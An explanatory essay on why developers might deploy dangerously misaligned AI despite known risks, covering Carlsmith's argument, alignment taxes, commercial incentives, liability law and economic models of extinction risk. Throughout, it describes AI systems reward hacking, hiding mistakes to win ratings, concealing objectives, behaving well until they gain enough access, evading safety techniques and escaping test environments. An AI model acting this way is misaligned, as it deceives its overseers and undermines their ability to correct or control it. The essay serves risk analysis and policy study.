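# Why dangerously misaligned AI might be built and deployed despite known risks

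## What is the claim that dangerous AI would be deployed?

Warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe rest on two claims. The engineering claim is that it is hard to build a very capable AI system that reliably pursues what its makers want. The other claim, the deployment premise, is that companies, governments or others would build and use unreliable systems despite a publicly known risk. If nobody did so, the engineering problem would not lead to disaster, however hard it was.

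### How developers make and test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are the companies or state projects that train these models. The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. It measures the error in the model's output and adjusts the weights slightly to make the same error less likely next time.

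The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers usually build an AI system. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and audio. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet suited to any particular use. In post-training, developers refine it by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they do not, relying on human raters or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. They alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Then they connect the model to other software, such as a chat interface, filters for harmful content and tools for browsing the web.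 Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A developer chooses a model's training data and rewards, then observes how it behaves. Engineers cannot look up the aims behind that behaviour, if the model has any. Researchers are trying to read those aims from the model's weights, but they still understand the inner workings of models poorly, and most of what a developer knows about a new model comes from tests.

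Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers, among other things, the ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, find and exploit software flaws, and automate AI research. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. On alignment, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. It released the model with safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that test results before release do not reliably predict risk in real use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

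Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether by the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff. A developer that uses a system for its own work has deployed it internally, whether or not it also releases the system publicly. External deployment can be open to everyone or restricted. For example, the current Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

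### What counts as misaligned

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would not approve. Misalignment is different from incompetence, such as getting a sum wrong, because a misaligned model may be very good at what it does.

Misalignment can arise because the reward used in training is only a proxy for what people want. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent ignored the finish line and went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also describes a healthcare screening system, in use in 2019, that had learned to predict the cost of care as a measure of illness. Hospitals spend less on Black patients, who have unequal access to care, so the system rated them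 as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. A system's aim can also match the intended one throughout training and diverge only in new situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. There is less evidence for this, and the few examples so far are open to interpretation.

The screening system went into use because its flaw was not apparent, whereas the burning boat's flaw was too obvious for anyone to put it in charge of anything. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, large-scale harm would require a system whose wrong aim is subtle enough for people to deploy it where the stakes are high, but which then departs drastically from what they wanted.

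Writers differ widely on how wrong an AI system's aims must be for it to count as misaligned. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on situations in which humans drink green tea. The plain definition counts this system as misaligned, even though no catastrophe follows. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call the most powerful systems misaligned only if deploying them would leave the human species unable to survive. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses an intermediate standard, which is whether a system's objectives would lead it to try to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, on the inputs it would actually meet in use. A system with somewhat bad objectives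 might therefore pass if its abilities and surroundings never gave it reason to seek power. A dangerously misaligned system is one that is misaligned and also capable enough that acting on its aims could cause catastrophic harm.

### From a hard problem to a catastrophe

Even if alignment turns out to be extremely difficult, it does not follow that anyone will be hurt. Carlsmith points out that if engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, people would simply not fly. Similarly, if house-cleaning robots killed cats because engineers could not give them the right objectives, companies would have no profitable robots to sell. We should also expect more caution when the stakes are higher. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders, and anyone who creates a doomsday virus has a strong personal reason to keep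 it in the laboratory.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If everyone declined to use a system whose aims they could not verify, the alignment problem would lead to delayed products and lost benefits. The one exception is a system that breaks out of its test environment without anyone having decided to use it, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. Otherwise, the harm requires a decision, or a series of small decisions, to give the system influence over the world.

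The deployment premise is the claim that people would build dangerously misaligned systems and put them to real use even though the risk is known. It does not require anyone to want a misaligned system, or most developers to be careless. Carlsmith's version depends on such systems being "superficially attractive to deploy". He worries about systems that perform well in tests and promise real profit or advantage, but would seek power in some situation that comes up later. He argues that these may be much easier to build than systems that would never do so. He does not expect anyone to deliberately launch a system that is plainly failing to do what they want.

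Carlsmith also uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people will buy tables, and a carpenter can only make flammable ones, then in this sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though every customer would prefer fireproof ones. In the same way, there can be strong incentives to deploy risky AI even if nobody wants the risk.

In 2021, Carlsmith divided the full argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. First, it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would involve (65%). Second, there will be strong incentives to build them (80%). Third, it will be much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways if deployed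 than to build ones that would, but that are still superficially attractive to deploy (40%). Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%). Fifth, some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%). Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential (95%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, but in May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

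In Carlsmith's argument, the deployment claim follows from three of the six premises together: people have reason to build these systems, the dangerous kind is easier to make and looks good enough, and so some of it ends up in use. No single premise states the claim outright. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* instead uses one premise, that humanity will soon develop and deploy "a wide range of misaligned artificial agents". This is a stronger claim than Carlsmith's, which requires only that some such systems be deployed.

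Much of his doubt about the third premise, which he puts at 40%, concerns people. He thinks full alignment will probably be very hard, but he is much less sure that systems that would go wrong in practice will still look attractive to the people deciding whether to deploy them. He expects those people to face public backlash, regulation, liability and danger to themselves, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems unless a system actively and successfully deceives its testers. In a shorter version of the argument, which leaves out the premise about strong incentives, he lowers the figure to 35%, because fewer flawed systems would look worth deploying without those incentives. The best-known statement of the argument therefore treats the deployment premise as an open empirical question. Sceptics go further and hold that ordinary commercial and legal pressure would make developers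 cautious.

### The routes to deployment

People deciding whether to deploy an AI system can go wrong in what they believe about it or in which costs and benefits they count. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, similarly distinguishes people who wrongly think a system is safe from people who dismiss the risk or have reason to play it down.

Critch and Krueger make finer distinctions using a decision tree. They suppose that an AI technology humanity cannot survive has been deployed, then work backward to how that happened.

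- If no single team was responsible for developing it, the case is one of uncoordinated development.
- If one team was responsible but failed to see how powerful the system was or would become, the case is unrecognised prepotence. "Prepotent" is their word for AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and that no group of people could stop.
- If the team saw the power but not the misalignment, the case is unrecognised misalignment.
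- If the team saw both and the system went into use against its wishes, the deployment was involuntary.
- Whatever remains is voluntary deployment.

The tree also covers systems that are harmless at launch but become dangerous later because they gain new abilities or their surroundings change.

Two of the five branches are failures to recognise the danger, and Critch and Krueger argue that they go together. A team that misjudges what its system can do will have planned its safety work on false assumptions, so it is more likely to have missed a misaligned aim as well. A developer can make these mistakes without being reckless, by running tests and wrongly trusting the results.

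A developer may also see the danger and accept it. The ARCHES tree fits real organisations less well here. Its examples of voluntary deployment are people indifferent to human survival, a military or terrorist group that hopes to threaten its enemies with the system, and developers misled by bad moral arguments. It has no obvious place for an ordinary company that thinks its system is probably safe, puts the chance of disaster at a few per cent and goes ahead, because it treats recognition of danger as either present or absent. The later scheme in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) fits better. It distinguishes creators who did not expect their technology to pose a substantial risk from creators who did and allowed the harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. *TASRA* calls the latter "willful indifference" and compares it to pollution. Carlsmith thinks some actors might knowingly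 run a real, though probably not overwhelming, risk of their own death, as people have done for glory, ideology or military victory. Anthropic's decision in September 2026 is a much milder case of knowingly accepting a risk. The company had not found that its model was dangerous, but it had raised its published estimate of catastrophic risk, and it went ahead.

Pressure from rivals can push a developer to deploy a system that it would otherwise have held back. ARCHES has no branch for this. Critch and Krueger treat a race as a social condition that makes every branch more likely, since teams in a hurry test less, coordinate less and guard their systems less well, and a military group that is losing might deploy in desperation. That seems right as an account of causes, because the same pressure can make one company overlook a warning and another read it and carry on. Racing still deserves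 separate treatment as a route to deployment, because the developer would not have deployed the system without that pressure.

Sometimes there is no clear decision to deploy a dangerous system. Critch and Krueger imagine one group that runs a powerful but limited system for managing machine-learning work, while another group publishes an algorithm. The system learns of the algorithm, uses it to gain the ability it lacked, and becomes an unstoppable system that neither group built. On a smaller scale, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in the "flash crash" of 2010 and, by Critch and Russell's account, took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the loss afterwards. Deployment can also be involuntary, through a laboratory accident, a theft, or a system that escapes on its own. Carlsmith notes that even inside one company,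 deployment can be gradual, with many separate choices each giving a system a little more influence.

### What "knowingly" means

The claim that AI developers would knowingly deploy dangerous systems can mean two things. One is that developers know that AI in general could be catastrophic. This is hard to dispute. In 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and any frontier developer that deploys a system now does so knowing of that warning. The other meaning is that developers know that the particular system they are deploying is dangerously misaligned. By definition, a developer that fails to recognise the danger does not know this, and where no one made a clear decision there may be nobody to whom the claim could apply. A developer that accepts the danger can know it, as can some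 that act under pressure from rivals, but even they are more likely to see a worrying probability of danger than to be certain of it. Carlsmith's third premise allows for all of these cases, since he states it so that it holds "even if relevant decision-makers don't know".

These cases need different kinds of prevention. Where developers don't recognise the danger, Critch and Krueger call for a rigorous science of detecting power and misalignment. To prevent voluntary deployment, they call for ways to keep the technology from misguided people, and to prevent races, they call for weaker incentives to take socially unacceptable risks. A law that punished reckless release would do little about a developer who had tested a system carefully and wrongly concluded that it was safe.

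## Why would anyone want a misaligned system, and what would a safer one cost?

Customers want software that writes code, answers enquiries or analyses data, and they may buy a misaligned system because it does these things well. A developer who suspects that a system is misaligned has to decide whether fixing it is worth the money, the time and any loss of quality.

### Why a misaligned system can still be useful

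Developers keep adjusting a model in post-training until it does its tasks well, so a finished model is good at most of what it was trained to do. Models with many different aims could all perform this well. One might aim to help the user. Another might aim for high ratings, which usually requires helping the user. A third might have an unrelated aim and work well because poor work would lead the developer to retrain or withdraw it. All three would write much the same code for an ordinary programming task.

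The last of these requires the understanding of power that Carlsmith includes in his first premise. He argues that a capable system that plans ahead will tend to have reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. A commercial AI system keeps its access to computers, data and money by being good at its job. Similarly, an accountant who intends to steal may keep excellent books for years, because the theft depends on being trusted.

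These models behave differently only where their aims conflict with what people want. The model that aims for ratings behaves like the helpful one until it can get a better rating by hiding a mistake. The model with an unrelated aim might act on it only when it has enough access to succeed. Such situations can be very rare. Suppose an AI coding system does something seriously harmful once in every ten million tasks. A programmer who gives it 20 tasks a day would wait almost 1,400 years, on average, to see this, so they have no reason to stop paying for it. If the developer's customers together run 100 million tasks a day, it happens ten times a day on average.

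An obviously broken product, such as a drill that overheats, is different because customers find out within weeks and return it, and the manufacturer loses money. Even a rare mechanical fault has no tendency to occur when it would do the most harm. Carlsmith makes a similar contrast with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it. A manufacturer can also estimate how often drills fail by running a thousand of them in a workshop. Such testing is less reliable for a system that may behave differently when it recognises a test.

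Some kinds of misalignment hurt sales. A coding model may learn to exploit flaws in its training rewards, as the boat-racing agent did. This is called reward hacking, and it may lead the model to write programs that pass the automatic checks but don't work. Paying customers soon complain. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers can see, but much less of one to look for faults that customers will probably never encounter.

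Anthropic has described this combination of usefulness and doubt in its own business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told prospective shareholders its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. The company warned that misaligned behaviour in that work could introduce weaknesses into its systems or into the training of future models, and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Companies list risks broadly in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that any current model has a hidden aim. But Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to put it in writing, and it still uses the models for this work.

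### How strong the commercial pull is

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. These figures come from an amended securities filing of 2 November, described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought at short notice.

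Anthropic's rival OpenAI has less revenue and loses far more. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, nearly 50% more than in the previous one and almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts its operating loss at more than $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion. The two companies' losses aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's is an adjusted figure, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. On its own adjusted measure, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue.

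The companies have also promised to spend money they have not yet earned. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It expects to make a further $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments not included in that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The company can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing very fast, and it expects that growth to come from more capable models.

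A delay of a few months would probably not bankrupt Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September and then raised money in the largest stock market debut on record. It also has some legal room to give up profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document with which it registered its shares for sale, explains that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the filing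 plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, without which it expects to lose to its rivals.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra money or time needed to build an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one, or the performance lost by doing so. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the idea central to his 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment*. He expects alignment to remain a problem even as systems become more competent, so someone has to bear this tax.

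EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises Christiano's view that there are two ways to deal with an alignment tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them agree that all will pay. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms developers already use. Reducing the tax relies less on developers' goodwill, because even a developer that cares little about safety may choose the safe version of a system if the tax is close to zero.

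Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT.

A performance tax is the loss of ability that alignment causes. Researchers usually measure it by comparing a model's scores on standard tests before and after alignment training. Leike proposes measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs to get back to the original score, which is easier to convert into money. If the aligned model has to produce two answers to every question and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, it uses twice the computing, a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%, or 40% if the four come on top of a first attempt, which seems to be how Leike counts them.

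A development tax is the cost of doing the alignment work, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to human raters. Leike's rough guess is that aligning InstructGPT, the first version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Most of this expense does not depend on a model's size, so the same work would be a smaller share of a bigger model's cost, although developers may well choose to spend more on aligning it.

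A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having an aligned one. The process Leike describes has seven steps, from collecting prompts to a final human evaluation, and most of them need several attempts. OpenAI took about nine months to complete the process for GPT-3. By the time Leike was writing, the company could do it in about three, because it could reuse data and code.

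Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch between companies' models. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely used, though he notes that the products differed in other ways too. Customers still seem to care about modest differences in 2026. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, and The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. But Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% over the same period, so a company with a good enough product can probably charge somewhat more than its rivals.

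### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has just finished a model that it expects to earn an extra $1 billion a month, after costs, for the six months before a successor replaces it. Its safety team has found signs that the model sometimes hides its mistakes on long tasks. The team proposes more training, which would take two months and cost $100 million. The safer model would need 10% more computing to do equally good work, and the developer expects to spend $1.5 billion a month on computing for customers.

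The delay costs $2 billion in lost earnings. The performance tax is $150 million a month, or $900 million over six months. With the $100 million for development, the total is $3 billion. Two-thirds of that comes from the delay, and very little from the alignment work itself.

A manager who thought only about money would weigh the $3 billion cost of the extra training against the losses it might prevent. If a public failure of the model would cost the company $30 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the training is worth paying for when it lowers the probability of such a failure by more than 10 percentage points, because 10% of $30 billion is $3 billion. If the failure would instead destroy a company worth $1.25 trillion, like OpenAI, a reduction of about a quarter of one percentage point is enough. Even from a selfish point of view, the right decision depends on how much a failure would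 cost and how much the training would lower its probability. Nobody knows either number, whereas the $3 billion would appear in the company's next financial forecast.

The safety team in this example also has a stronger case than most real teams would, because it has already found something. More often, the team would be asking for two months to look for a fault that may not exist. If a rival releases a similar model during the delay, some customers may leave for good, which would raise the cost above $2 billion.

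A company would be more likely to pay for a safer system if customers would notice the fault, if it expected to bear much of the damage itself, or if the law made its rivals pay as well. It also needs enough cash to delay a launch and someone with the authority to insist on the delay. Rohan Sharma, a member of an OECD expert group on AI risk, makes this argument about delay in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026). He recommends that before approving a launch, a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue, what the company has promised customers, and what would happen to staff pay. He argues that a board that budgets for going faster but not for waiting "has already tilted the decision".

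### What researchers have measured

Early results were encouraging. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tried simple methods, such as giving a model a long prompt with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The benefits grew with model size, and the methods did not make large models perform worse. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) then trained models of many sizes on people's judgments of which of two answers was better. Small models got worse at a wide range of language tests, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before without worked examples and about as well as before with them.

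OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT was similar. Leike writes that the first version did worse on some tests of question answering and translation, and that OpenAI mostly removed the loss by mixing some of the original pre-training text into the alignment training. Yet customers liked the result much better, so for most of them the alignment tax was negative. In one comparison, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the unaligned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Unaligned models of that period were hard to use because, as Leike puts it, they "aren't trying to help you".

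*Safety Tax* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), a more recent experiment, found a large positive tax in a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. The researchers took a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason this way, trained it to handle harmful requests safely, and then tested its safety and reasoning. Before the safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful requests and averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science.

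The result depended on the examples. When the examples showed the model thinking very briefly and then refusing, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the average reasoning score fell to 32.5%, about half of what it had been. When the examples showed longer reasoning about the request, the reasoning score fell only to 56.3%, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful requests.

This experiment probably overstates how much performance a frontier developer would lose. Huang and colleagues used a simple method and added the safety training as a separate stage after the reasoning training. A company with more staff and data can train for both together, and InstructGPT suggests that developers can recover some of the performance lost on a first attempt. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that the encouraging results of 2021 and 2022 apply to every later kind of model.

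All of these measurements have a more serious limit. They test whether a model is helpful and refuses harmful requests, but dangerous misalignment concerns what a system would do in rare, high-stakes situations. To measure the performance tax of avoiding it, researchers would need an aligned model and a misaligned one of otherwise similar design, and would need to know which was which. They cannot yet make that distinction reliably for the most capable models.

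On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026) and postponed some product launches (IANS, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, 2026).

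Only part of the delay's cost is alignment tax, because the delay was also meant to protect the model's weights from theft. In its prospectus, Anthropic had mentioned only that reason for a delay of more than a month, which may well be the same one. Because Anthropic kept selling its existing models, the delay cost it only the extra revenue the next model would have brought in by arriving earlier, not six weeks of total revenue, which would be nearly $8 billion at the third quarter's rate. Even so, a leading company chose to accept a noticeable cost within two weeks of listing its shares.

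### When the tax is small and when it is large

The alignment tax is close to zero, or even negative, when alignment means doing what customers already want in situations they often meet. Following instructions, admitting mistakes and writing code that really works are selling points. This is probably why ordinary chatbots have become both more helpful and better behaved with little legal pressure.

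The extra cost of a safer system, or its tax, is also easier to pay when the company isn't selling the result. Leike gives the example of using AI to do alignment research. Suppose the computing for that research would normally cost 1% as much as developing a new model. If a safer system needed eleven times as much computing for the same research, a tax of 1,000%, the research would cost 11% as much as developing the model. A company might accept that, since its research system does not have to compete for customers. Delay would still matter, because the research has to finish before the next model needs it.

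The alignment tax is likely to be large when a safe system has to do less of what customers will pay for. Customers want AI agents that work for hours without supervision, with access to their files, accounts and other software. A developer that cannot rule out that its agent has a hidden aim would have to limit that access or have a person approve important actions, and every approval makes the agent slower and more expensive. Making the agent more pleasant or obedient in everyday use would not remove the need for these limits.

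The tax also grows when people can no longer judge a model's work. The process that OpenAI cut from nine months to three depended on human raters who could tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike warns that more capable models will eventually do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and that developers will then need help from other AI systems. The delay would then depend on how long the necessary research took, which is much harder to predict than the length of a familiar process. Anthropic has told investors that it may become less able to measure how aligned its models are as the models get better at evading its safety techniques.

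In the extreme case, nobody may know how to build a safe version of the system. More money would not solve that, at least not in time, so the only safe choice would be to do without the system and give up everything it could have earned. Carlsmith's third premise, that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, describes a world close to this. Developers in such a world would lose the most by being cautious when the systems were most valuable.

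## Why might a developer accept more risk than society would?

The manager who weighs a $3 billion delay against the cost of a public failure is counting only the company's losses. In a catastrophe, most of the losses would fall on people who had no part in the decision, which economists call an externality. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. People who burn fuel get all the benefit but share the damage from the emissions with the whole world, so they burn more than they would if they had to pay for all of that damage. Similarly, he argues, deploying a possibly misaligned system can be rational for a company and still be a very bad bet for society.

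### Two thresholds for the same risk

Suppose a company expects to gain B by deploying a system that has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in which the company loses L. A company that cares only about its average profit will deploy if B > p × L, so it accepts any risk below B/L. L cannot be larger than everything the company has, however much damage the system does.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could gain $10 billion by deploying an AI that might cause a catastrophe costing society $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. The company can lose no more than its own value, so it would accept a risk of up to 1%. Someone who had to bear the whole loss would accept only 0.01%. If the actual risk is 0.5%, the company's expected loss is $5 billion, so it goes ahead, even though society's expected loss is $500 billion.

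The company's customers benefit too, which narrows the gap. If they gained another $90 billion, society's threshold would rise to 0.1%, still a tenth of the company's. Smaller companies have less to lose, so their thresholds are higher. For the same $10 billion gain, a company worth $50 billion would accept up to a 20% risk.

The comparison with emissions is weaker in one respect, because people who launch a dangerous AI system might die from it, whereas emitters personally lose little, and much later. Carlsmith replies that any single launch may add very little to the danger. Twenty launches, each with an independent 0.5% risk of catastrophe, carry a total risk of about 9.5%.

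Ordinary businesses that use AI can also impose risks on others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling but the cost of having a person check the result does not. Using unchecked work eventually becomes profitable. The business keeps the savings, while hidden faults build up in systems that other people rely on. This prediction is theoretical, but risk could plausibly grow this way without any dramatic decision.

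### What liability law can do

If courts could make companies pay for all the harm they cause, a company would accept only as much risk as society would. The law professor Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that investigators can often trace harm from AI to one system and one company, which is harder to do with emissions. He sees two main obstacles to making AI companies pay in full under current US law.

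One obstacle to holding a developer liable is that victims would have to prove it failed to take reasonable care, which means identifying a precaution that would have prevented the injury. That is hard when even the developer cannot fully explain the model's behaviour. Victims also can't argue that the developer should not have built or deployed the system, because the law does not treat that as a reasonable precaution.

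A company may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any one company could cover. Once damages reach the value of everything a company owns, a worse disaster costs it nothing more. If a catastrophe killed everyone or left AI systems in control, no court could make the company pay.

Legislators have done little to close this gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI caps penalties at $1 million per violation. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the law does not focus on liability for harm. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Tech Policy Press).

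### Making companies pay in advance

Weil proposes to remove the problem of proof through strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. US law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

He proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to cover harms that would be too large to pay for. When a system causes a small harm that is related to a much larger risk, the court would charge the company for the larger risk too. Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto other companies' computers and does $10 million of damage. If the court decides that such an incident had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a $100 trillion catastrophe, it would add $10 billion in punitive damages. The company would therefore pay for the risk before a catastrophe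 that could destroy the company or kill the people it would owe.

This would require a large change in the law, because courts currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that did not happen. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the change would be constitutional and expects courts' estimates of the risk to vary widely. If the court in the example had estimated the risk at one in a million, the extra charge would have been $100 million. Trout also suspects that companies would see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research.

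Weil concedes a more basic weakness in his scheme, which works poorly if developers expect few small incidents before a large one. It might even encourage them to eliminate the small incidents without doing much about the large one. This matters for misalignment because a system that behaves well until it has enough power to succeed would produce no near misses to punish. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that courts could not reasonably make a leading company pay for harm done by rivals it had provoked into moving faster.

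Weil would therefore also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could not train or deploy a system until an insurer agreed to cover it. But insurers can cover only a small part of the possible loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, a sum the largest technology companies could pay themselves. He argues that the benefit would come from insurers inspecting developers and refusing to cover careless ones. Critics reply that insured companies have less reason to be careful, and that insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers or settle for superficial checks. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, accepts that these problems occur. He favours a narrow requirement, under which one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers,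 would cover only catastrophes.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would also leave the people it protects worse off if it raised their insurance costs by more than the benefit of greater safety.

Trout's earlier paper suggests having developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, before anything goes wrong, based on experts' estimates of the risk. This could work without a near miss or anyone surviving to sue, but the experts would have to be roughly right, and someone would have to decide how much risk is worth taking.

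### How much risk should society accept?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) weighs faster economic growth against human survival. In his first model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a person's annual consumption. For every future year, using AI for another year therefore brings a gain worth 10% of annual consumption and an expected loss worth 6% (1% of six times annual consumption), so society should continue. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should never start.

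As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so society should eventually stop running the AI. When to stop depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If every doubling of consumption is equally good (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling is only half as good as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones calls the model's yearly risks "completely made up", and the results are useful mainly for showing how much depends on the assumptions.

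His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start, and he uses it to find how large a risk of extinction is worth taking. The model also allows for AI so productive that consumption becomes infinite, and for medical advances that halve the death rate.

| Value of each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
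| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because there is a limit to how good wealth can make a life. Longer lives justify a much larger gamble, because the gain and the loss are then both years of life, so the gain does not shrink as people get richer.

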